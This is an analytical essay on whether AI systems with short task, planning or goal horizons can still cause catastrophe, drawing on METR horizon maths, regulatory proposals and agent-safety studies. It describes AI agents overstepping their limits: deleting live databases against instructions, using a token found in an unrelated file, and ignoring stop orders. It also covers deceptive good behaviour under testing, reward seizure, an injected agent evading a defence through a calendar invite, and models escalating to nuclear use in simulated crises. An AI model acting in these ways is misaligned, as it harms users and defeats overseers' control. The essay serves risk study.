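# Can short-horizon AI systems cause catastrophe? An objection to judging AI risk by horizon

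## What "horizon" means and how it is used to judge AI risk

People who study AI risk often judge a system by its horizon, which can mean the length of the tasks it can complete, how far ahead it plans, or how long its goals last. They consider systems with longer horizons more dangerous. The short-horizon objection is that a catastrophe may not require a long horizon in any of these senses, because one irreversible act, one dangerous answer, many copies failing together, or a goal that ends with the task might be enough. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, the lasting collapse of vital systems, or the permanent loss of human control.

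Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes a small example of a riskier task that involved less autonomy. The company had its model Claude rate nearly a million individual actions by AI agents (AI systems with tools that let them run code, send messages or control equipment) from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, which means the agents were mostly following explicit human instructions. Routine automated checks on the health of a computer system averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, so judging the two tasks by autonomy would put their risks in the wrong order. The example is limited because some of these actions may have been simulations, a sodium fire is not a catastrophe, and autonomy is related to horizon but not the same.

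### Four kinds of horizon

The word covers at least four different quantities, and arguments about AI risk slide between them easily.

- *Task horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
- *Planning horizon* is how many steps, or how much time, ahead a system takes into account when it chooses an action.
- *Goal horizon* is how far into the future the outcomes lie that a system is trying to bring about.
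- *Run length* is how long a system works, by the clock, before it stops or a person steps in.

A system can have a short horizon in one of these senses and a long horizon in the other three, so "short-horizon system" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the sense.

Planning horizon, or how far ahead an agent looks, is a standard textbook notion. The section *Agent Design Space* of *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* illustrates it with a dog. When its owner calls, the dog runs back for a reward it will get a little later, so it looks some way ahead. It plausibly does nothing for a reward several months away, whereas people work now to have a holiday next year.

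Planning and goal horizons usually go together, but they can differ. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described an example called Boxed Myopic AI in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The design puts an agent in a sealed room with a human operator and divides its activity into episodes, each a set of actions that share one reward. The operator has to press a button to leave, and pressing it ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside the room can change the reward it is trying to earn. An intelligent enough agent of this kind would understand how its words might affect the whole world but would give those effects no weight. In this literature, "myopic" means giving no weight to anything after the current action or episode. The same agent might solve a problem that would take a human expert a month,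 so its task horizon could be very long even though its goal horizon ended with the episode.

The widest gap in practice is between task horizon and run length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% task horizon of nearly five hours. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic warned against comparing the METR and Claude Code figures directly. METR's figure is based on how long the work would take a person, and it comes from tests with no human interaction or real-world consequences. The Claude Code figures measure elapsed time in ordinary use, where people hand over small jobs and Claude pauses to ask about them.

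METR explains in the FAQ in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can act by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than humans do. METR also doesn't add up the lengths of separate tasks. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people, or many copies of an AI, could split them. A long task in METR's sense is one where each step depends on the results of earlier steps, as in debugging a complicated program.

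An agent can also run for a long time while doing only short tasks. For example, an agent that watches an inbox and flags urgent messages could run for a year without doing anything that would take a person more than a minute.

### How METR computes a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduces a three-step method for estimating a task horizon, which can't be timed directly.

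The first step is to measure how long tasks take humans. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool that simulates financial trades run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers estimated the lengths of the other 21 tasks.

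Second, each model made about eight attempts at each task, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark was roughly what a competent human achieved.

Third, fit a curve. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the researchers described the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

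$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are two numbers fitted separately for each model. The fitting procedure picks the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most likely, and gives less weight to any one task that has many near-duplicates in the set. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t/h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% task horizon. The slope *β* sets how sharply success falls away on either side of *h*.

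Turning the equation round gives the task length at which the model should succeed with any chosen probability, which is the form METR uses to report its results:

$$t(p) = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% horizon, 1/0.8 − 1 is 1/4, so if *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a quarter of which is just under 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so the slope for that model must have been close to 1. The gap between the two horizons narrows as the curve gets steeper and widens as it gets shallower. With *β* at 2, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 implies about twelve hours at 50% and little more than one hour at 80%, which corresponds to a *β* of roughly 0.6.

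The choice of 50% matters for judging risk because different uses require different success rates. A business that wants a job done properly cares about the 80% or 99% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon. Someone who can retry freely and needs to succeed only once cares about the horizon at a low success rate, which is longer. At a 10% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 is 9, so if *β* is 1, the model with the 59-minute horizon should complete tasks of almost nine hours one time in ten.

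That calculation is rough, because a 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, and the chance of success can vary from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the last group. By May 2026, METR was also describing measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks.

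### Why a longer horizon looks more dangerous

Unlike an agent with a short plan, an agent with months ahead of it can gather money, computing power or access, behave well while people are watching, make itself hard to switch off, and still have time to use what it gained.

The best-known version of this argument in a policy setting appears in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. If an advanced system's objective is to maximise its reward and humans can withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to end their control over the reward if it ever gets the chance. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* extends this reasoning to long-term planning agents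 in general.

A toy calculation shows how the length of an agent's horizon affects whether it gains by seizing control. Suppose an agent earns half a point per step for doing its job honestly, and would earn a full point per step if it controlled the system that hands out the points. Seizing control takes 100 steps, during which the agent earns nothing. With *T* steps left that count towards its goal, honest work earns *T*/2 points and seizing control earns *T* − 100. Seizing control earns more only when *T* is above 200, so an agent with a goal horizon of 150 steps does better by working honestly. This is the basic argument that short horizons make AI safer. The calculation also shows the basis for the objection, since the threshold is this high only because seizing control is assumed to be slow. If it took a single step, it would earn more than honest work at any horizon longer than two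 steps.

The same logic applies to deception. Cohen argued against relying on tests, telling the Center for AI Policy that an agent able to recognise a test can work out that it will reach the real world only if it passes, and that it should therefore appear well-behaved. Only an agent whose goals extend beyond the end of the test has a reason to do this. Researchers could publish years of good results on agents too weak to recognise a test, but those results would not show how agents that can recognise one will behave.

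The third strand is about skill and applies to task horizon. Long tasks often involve unexpected obstacles, so a system that completes them must be good at noticing that something has gone wrong and finding another way. Kwa and colleagues found evidence of this in failed attempts. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, an OpenAI model released about a year later, the figure was 2 of 32. The researchers concluded that better recovery from mistakes was one of the main reasons task horizons had risen. Some of the skills a system uses to work around a broken software library are also ones it would need to work around a person trying to stop it.

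The first two of these arguments are about incentives and depend on assumptions. Cohen says his version covers only agents that form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, act rationally under uncertainty, cannot rule out that tampering with their reward would be worthwhile, and have some way to take over. He makes no claim about how likely anyone is to build such an agent. The skill argument rests on better data, but METR's number measures only skill, not motive.

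### Three proposals that rely on horizon

Cohen and colleagues want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to support the ban with mandatory reporting and controls on the resources needed to build them. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. This definition combines planning horizon with goal horizon, and doesn't include run length or METR's task horizon.

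The proposal calls for a ban, where most regulation would require a safety test, because a valid test seems impossible. A very capable agent might escape if the test gives it a real chance to, and it might recognize the test if the chance is fake. The proposal uses horizon to identify the type of system and a separate judgement about capability to identify the dangerous systems of that type. For the capability judgement, Cohen suggested a list of dangerous capabilities, along with estimates of the computing power needed to train a system that has them. He accepts that harmless long-term planning agents could exist in principle, even "magnificent" ones, and that a ban would cover some of them, but he says nobody knows how to tell them from the dangerous ones in advance.

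In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami proposes limiting the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a human has to step in. This limit is similar to run length, but it counts actions instead of minutes, and a regulator could choose to count only actions that affect the outside world. He prefers it to the usual measure, the computing power used in training, because much of recent agents' ability comes from reasoning they do after training. He also prefers it to monitoring the state of the world, which nobody can fully observe.

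His rule works like mathematical induction. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk, regulators may treat sequences of *T* actions as acceptable. They may then let agents run that far, collect evidence, and extend the limit again. A developer would file a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit, and the safety record of shorter sequences.

Osogami's argument by induction starts from the premise that single actions are harmless. He thinks developers can ensure this because humans choose what an agent is able to do and can leave out anything inherently dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action, such as searching the web, writing a document or calling a piece of software, should be safe on its own in normal circumstances. He concedes that the length of a sequence is not a direct proxy for risk, but claims that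 the space of dangerous sequences grows with length, which is hard to dispute. An agent with 50 permitted actions has 2,500 possible sequences of two and more than 300 million of five. But the number of harmless sequences grows too, so the count alone does not show how much more likely harm becomes. The premise also depends heavily on circumstances being normal, since a command that is usually routine can sometimes be disastrous.

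In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used horizon for a more hopeful purpose, dividing AI systems by whether they pursue short-term or long-term goals. They define an agent as having a goal when pursuit of that goal is, in retrospect, the simplest explanation of its behaviour. A short-term goal ends in a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a chess game, a bridge design or a piece of software that meets a specification. A long-term goal, such as maximising a country's income over a generation or taking over the world, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out.

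Barak and Edelman then asked who would win a contest between long-term AI and humans helped by short-term AI, and doubted that the long-term AI would have a decisive edge. The world is chaotic enough that extra intelligence improves predictions less and less as the horizon grows, much as the best weather model loses its advantage over simple averages after a couple of weeks. Long-term AI is also harder to train. If every step of a task carries a 1% chance of a dead end, a system rewarded only at the end will get there in 37% of attempts at a 100-step task, but in only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task. So they expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and most of AI's value to come from systems with short-term goals. Such systems could also help guard against long-term AI. Barak and Edelman acknowledged that training in short episodes might accidentally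 produce long-term goals, but thought preventing this would be easier than aligning an AI built to care about the distant future.

### Two forms of the objection

The objection has a strong form, about what is possible, and a practical form, about what is useful.

1. If a long horizon is necessary for an AI catastrophe, then no system with a short horizon could bring one about.
2. At least one realistic route to catastrophe is open to a system with a short horizon: a single irreversible action, a single dangerous answer, the same error across many copies, or harmful pursuit of a goal that ends with the task.
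3. So a long horizon is not necessary for an AI catastrophe.

One good example is enough to show that a short-horizon AI system can bring about a catastrophe, provided it is clear which horizon is short. Most of the dispute would be over what counts as bringing one about. Suppose a terrorist spends a year planning an attack and asks an AI one question during that time. The terrorist had a long horizon, even though the AI's was short by every measure. Someone who defends judging risk by horizon can say that the danger came from the human and the AI as a combined system, and that this system did plan ahead. The objector can answer that regulators have to decide what to do about the AI, and that they could not have seen the danger from its horizon.

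The practical form is about that decision.

1. A measure is good for ranking AI systems by danger only if the systems it places low are seldom seriously dangerous.
2. Danger also depends on what a system knows, what it is connected to and how many copies are running, and each of these can be high while the horizon is short.
3. Systems like that exist, or soon will, in numbers that matter.
4. So ranking systems by horizon misses serious danger.

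Neither form implies the other. Horizon could be an excellent predictor of catastrophe without being necessary for it, just as smoking is an excellent predictor of lung cancer but not necessary for it. A long horizon could also be necessary for catastrophe but useless for ranking models, if every leading model already had one. The third premise is the one that needs evidence, because it concerns how often exceptions occur, and a single vivid example cannot establish that.

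The strong form of the objection applies most directly to Osogami, whose induction fails at the first step if one permitted action can be catastrophic. It is much weaker against Cohen and his co-authors, who write about AI that escapes human control. In the interview, Cohen supported a California bill aimed at cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, which he described as hardly about loss of control at all, so he plainly does not think long-term planners are the only danger. The objection is weaker still against Barak and Edelman. They explicitly exclude misuse from their argument, though they call weapons, surveillance and misinformation real risks, and they said that short-term systems could carry many risks of their own. A chatbot that helped someone make a pathogen would therefore not be a counterexample to their thesis. To refute them, an objector would have to show short-horizon systems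 taking control away from humans who have short-horizon systems of their own.

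## Single actions that cannot be undone

Perhaps the simplest way for a short-horizon system to cause a catastrophe is to respond to an input with one action when it has access to something consequential. Suppose a model reads the pressure gauges on a tank of toxic gas and can open a vent. Checking the gauges would take an operator a few seconds. The model looks no further ahead than the vent, has no goal beyond setting it correctly, and stops once it has chosen a setting, so its horizon is short on all four measures. If it misreads one gauge and opens the vent beside a town, it releases toxic gas that nobody can recover.

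An action is irreversible if the people or systems in charge cannot undo its effects. The expected harm from a short-horizon AI system depends on how often it acts, how often it gets an action wrong, how bad the result is, and how much of the damage people can repair. None of these factors requires the system to plan or to have a motive. An AI that seized control in one move would be a different case, because its goals would matter.

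### How small error rates add up

Suppose a system takes *N* irreversible actions, and each has the same small probability *q* of being a mistake, independently of the others. The chance that one action goes right is 1 − *q*, and the chance that all of them go right is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, so

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

If each action has probability *q* of a mistake, the probability of at least one mistake in *N* actions passes one half when *N* reaches about 0.7/*q*. A system that errs on average once in 10,000 actions has more likely than not made a mistake by its 7,000th. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model share weaknesses, so their errors tend to cluster.

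Anthropic's February 2026 study, which included the sodium example, gives a realistic *N*. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude made these classifications and the risk ratings because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves.

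Taking 0.8% of the sample gives about 7,988 irreversible calls. With an illustrative error rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a 55% chance of at least one irreversible mistake. At 1 in a million the chance falls below 1%, and at 1 in 1,000 a mistake is almost certain.

The true error rate surely varies a lot from job to job. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test, ToolEmu, in which even the safest agent misused its tools 23.9% of the time. ToolEmu's scenarios were designed to bring out mistakes and its agents are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary work today. Still, it suggests that a developer would have to demonstrate an error rate of 1 in 10,000 before anyone relied on that number.

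The 55% figure is of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, though. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. A wrong email might lose the customer, but no number of wrong emails would cause mass death. An estimate would have to count only the calls where a mistake could be catastrophic, and this sample may well contain none. Anthropic also thought that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

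The figure for human involvement is also uncertain, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound. When they checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The two percentages aren't enough to work out how often a person was involved in the irreversible calls. Around 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement, and these could include all 7,988 irreversible calls or none of them.

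Another problem with using the study to settle the short-horizon question is that its sample underrepresents the systems the objection is about. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a row appears far more often than one that makes a single call and stops.

A catastrophe can happen even when *N* is small. A system that advises once a month for ten years on whether an incoming missile alert is real makes only 120 decisions. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 gives about a 1.2% chance of at least one wrong answer over the decade, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 11%. Most people would find either risk much less acceptable than a 55% chance of a badly addressed email.

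### What makes an action irreversible

Software people often treat an action as reversible if there is an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter standard. Exact restoration requires that someone has a full record of the earlier state, that whoever is responsible for the agent already has the authority to write that state back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. A log of what happened might meet the first condition and fail the other two. They sort agent actions into five classes:

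| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
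| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

Sending an email to an outsider falls in R4, because deleting the message does not make the reader forget it. Severity is deliberately left out of the classes, since an irreversible action can be trivial and a compensable one can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that AI agents can use and put 115 of them, or 21.5%, in R4. Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.8% is a share of the calls agents made rather than of the tools available, and agents spend most of their time on routine work. Waghmare and Sufi's labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, his ratings matched the drafts for 75 and were stricter for 67. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether a given action is reversible.

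In one of their recovery experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept the colleague's paragraph, but left the decision to a person when both edits touched the same line. In another test, dropping a database table that the agent had created returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but destroyed a row that someone had added since. After a browser tab was closed, an unsaved draft in a plain text box could be recovered in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. The same action can therefore be reversible on one machine and irreversible on another, so anyone who certifies an action as safe has to know the circumstances in which it is taken.

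Someone also has to notice the mistake. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built 50 tasks in which an agent must repair damage to a computer, such as exposed personal data or a malicious program. They found that agents made better repairs when a second model, trained on human preferences, chose among recovery plans. But they assume that something has already detected the harm and that there is a safe state to return to, which would not be the case after a true catastrophe.

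For severity, Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, offers a scale that grades a test run by the worst action the agent actually carried out:

- L0: no harmful effect.
- L1: a harmful attempt that some control blocked.
- L2: a reversible action that affects only the user.
- L3: an irreversible action that affects only the user.
- L4: an effect on another person, an outside address or shared data.
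- L5: an expansion of privilege, such as giving an outsider standing access to a document.
- L6: a chain of completed harmful actions that get worse from one step to the next.

Only L6 needs more than one action. Owiredu-Ashley tried the scale on four models reading mail and files that contained hidden instructions from an attacker. Three did nothing harmful. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, reached L4 in 60% of its undefended runs, L3 in another 8%, and L6 in only 2%. Most of the damage therefore came from single actions. The proportions partly reflect the choice of attacks, since only two could produce a chain of actions. Still, an evaluator who looked only for long harmful sequences would have missed nearly all the damage.

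### Agents that have deleted live data

Agents have also taken destructive actions outside tests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that he could not get the data back, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

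In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported a worse incident at the company, which makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database with a single call to its hosting provider, Railway. The same call deleted the backups Railway kept alongside the data. Crane had another copy, but it was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

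These cases support the mechanism fairly well, because neither agent needed a long plan to do the damage, and the outcome depended on whether a usable copy existed somewhere the agent could not reach. They are weaker examples of short-horizon systems, because both agents were in the middle of longer coding jobs when they went wrong. We also can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen, since people publicise disasters but rarely report that an agent left their database intact. The harm was serious for the businesses, but many orders of magnitude smaller than a catastrophe.

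### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

For a single action to cause a catastrophe and not just the loss of a database, the AI system needs access to something that can kill on a huge scale, most obviously nuclear weapons. Researchers can't test this with real weapons, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, tested five models in three starting scenarios, with ten simulations of each scenario per model. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The prompts told the models that their actions would have real consequences. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral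 scenario, which began without any conflict, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions for both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched them in about 7% of its actions.

Only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear strikes, but its eight countries together took nearly 600 actions in a typical simulation, so it averaged 1.2 strikes per simulation.

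Those models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options formed a ladder of 30 steps from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose simultaneously. Payne also built in accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side responsible would know that this was unintended.

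Over 21 games and 329 turns, Payne counted the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threats of an all-out strike in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The 95% figure may slightly overstate actual use, because Payne's numerical scale ranks a threat of all-out attack above a limited strike, so a side that went straight to the threat could be counted as having used tactical weapons.

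All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two cases came from the accident rule. In one of them, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the rule escalated them to total war. Nobody chose that outcome, and this case is the closest the experiment comes to a single irreversible action. It is not evidence of how often such accidents happen in reality, because Payne set the odds himself. At those odds, a side that takes ten nuclear-level actions has a 40% to 80% chance of at least one accident, so it is unsurprising that 86% of the games had one.

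GPT-5.2 passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It became much more dangerous with less time left, the reverse of what we would expect if danger simply rose with horizon. Claude's peak escalation hardly differed between the two kinds of game. The sample is small, and because Payne wrote the deadlines into the stories, it is hard to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the plot.

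The games are also a poor test of the pure single-action case. They ran for many turns, the models remembered what their opponents had done, and much of their reasoning concerned reputation and bluff. A model that escalates after 18 turns of manoeuvring isn't acting on a short planning horizon.

### How far the games are from a real chain of command

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. Whichever side picks the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory wins. The outcome counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn, so a leader who launches everything alone can win. A model that understands these rules has a reason to escalate that no real leader has. Payne also had no human players under the same rules for comparison, although he cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more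 aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English, and raises the possibility that models might show more restraint in other languages.

More importantly, each model in these games had sole authority to launch. Payne writes that nobody proposes giving language models that authority. Outside the games, AI is more likely to enter the chain of command at the warning stage. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and that its early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches. AI could improve how those systems process and check information before it reaches a decision-maker, and a better warning system could prevent a war. In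 *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

A warning system has a very short horizon, and a false alarm from one has nearly had serious consequences. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a few incoming American missiles. It had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. If the alarm had led to a retaliatory strike, the system would have contributed only one wrong output, without any plan or goals.

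The Petrov case is also the best argument against treating that output as the catastrophe, because several people stood between the alarm and a launch. If a warning system gives a false alarm once in 10,000 readings and the officers accept one false alarm in 100, only one reading in a million leads to a mistaken belief that an attack is under way. That figure is right only if the officers' errors are independent of the machine's. Rivera and colleagues worry that people who get used to an AI's advice will start carrying it out with little thought, in which case the officers would accept far more than one false alarm in 100. They would accept even more if they had only a few minutes and no other source of information.

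### Does the danger come from the access?

A natural reply is that the danger isn't really about AI, because people create it by connecting an unreliable system to something terrible and can remove it by not making that connection. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives this reply some support by arguing that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. A designer could put a very capable model at the lowest level. Osogami's premise that single actions are harmless also relies on designers being free to limit a model's autonomy.

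The reply is right about the cause, but it doesn't show that horizon is a good way to judge risk. A regulator wants to know whether a particular deployment is dangerous. If that depends on what the system can reach, the assessment should include access. An assessor who measured only horizon would approve a one-step system connected to a missile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) says that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems and warns that the safety frameworks needed to manage this are not in place.

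People also grant access without realising it. Nobody at PocketOS meant the agent to be able to delete the live database, but a token that allowed it was stored in a file. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence removed dangerous tools from the agent, including the one for sending email. The agent still sent the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The defence got a perfect score on the standard measure, which checked only for emails. The safety of a list of permitted actions depends on how well its author understands what each one can do, and the recovery experiments suggest that this is hard to understand even for actions on files and browser tabs.

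One way to narrow access is to require human approval based on how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see which actions different approval rules would have flagged. Requiring approval before any action that changed data would have flagged 18 of the 29 harmful actions they could trace to an attack. A stricter rule, which also treated sending data out as irreversible once the agent had read something, would have flagged all 29 and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement came from treating web browsing as a possible leak, and the replay couldn't test whether people would have responded sensibly to the requests. Neither rule depended on the agent's task horizon.

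The reply is more convincing at catastrophic scale. Access to a company's database leaks easily because thousands of people handle tokens and few of them are thinking about disaster. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and they deliberately guard the means of launching them. Accidental access of the kind that exposed PocketOS is much less likely there, so a single-action nuclear catastrophe would probably require a government to decide to rely on an AI's output, or to drift into doing so. His premise therefore looks weak for everyday damage and considerably stronger for mass death, though it doesn't rule out such a catastrophe.

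### Longer runs mean more actions

Horizon still matters on this route, because a system that works for longer usually takes more actions. Suppose 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible and it gets 1 in 10,000 of those wrong. A run of ten actions then has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, while a run of 10,000 actions has a chance of about 1 in 125. But a thousand runs of ten actions carry the same total risk as one run of 10,000. Total risk therefore depends on how many consequential actions a system takes across all its runs, and a short-horizon system in heavy use can easily take more of them than a long-horizon system that few people run.

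Longer work can also make each action riskier. Anthropic found apparent human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. An agent on a long run may also lose track of its instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent she had told to confirm before acting began deleting her email and ignored her orders to stop. Li, Fung and colleagues explain that agents have to condense their earlier context when they run out of room, and the condensed version can leave out a safety instruction. Yue's agent lost her instruction in this way. A system that answered once and stopped would not have needed to condense its context, although it could still have deleted the wrong email.

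## Dangerous help given in one response

A system that only answers questions cannot open a vent or delete a database, but the person who reads the answer can act on it. Suppose someone has spent two years trying to make a biological weapon and is stuck on one technical problem. They describe the problem to a chatbot, which replies in thirty seconds and then stops. The AI has supplied one piece of expertise to a person who already had the goal, the patience and the long plan.

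The chatbot did not need to run for long, make a plan or have a goal. Its task horizon might still be long, because the same problem could have taken a virologist three weeks.

### Uplift and expected harm

Researchers call the AI's contribution *uplift*, meaning the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from AI help, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ using those other tools and *p*₁ with the AI as well, then

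$$u = p_1 - p_0$$

and, over a year,

$$\text{expected extra harm} = A \times u \times D$$

where *A* is the number of attempts and *D* is the average damage from a success.

Uplift is a difference, so an answer can be alarming to read and still add almost nothing, for instance if a search engine would have turned up the same information. Measured uplift therefore depends heavily on what the model is compared with. The Amazon study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with ordinary internet search. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023. If attackers can already download a model that gives good answers, a new model adds little, even though AI as a whole has added plenty.

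A small uplift can matter if the damage is extreme. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Deaths per success | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, common attack | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 2,000 |
| Rare attempt at a pandemic | 20 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 5 million | 20,000 |

In the second row, 9,997 attempts in 10,000 fail even with AI help. The uplift is 2,000 times smaller than in the first row, but the expected harm is ten times greater because each success kills a million times as many people. The 20,000 is an average over many possible years. In more than 99% of them nobody succeeds, and in the rest millions of people die.

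The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out any deaths from attempts that the AI encourages. If the prospect of help led ten more people a year to try, each with a 0.03% chance of success, that would add another 15,000 expected deaths.

Nobody could measure an uplift this small directly. To detect a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 80,000 people in each group to try to start a pandemic. Instead, researchers measure uplift on parts of the task, where successes are common enough to count, and someone then has to judge what the result implies for a real attack.

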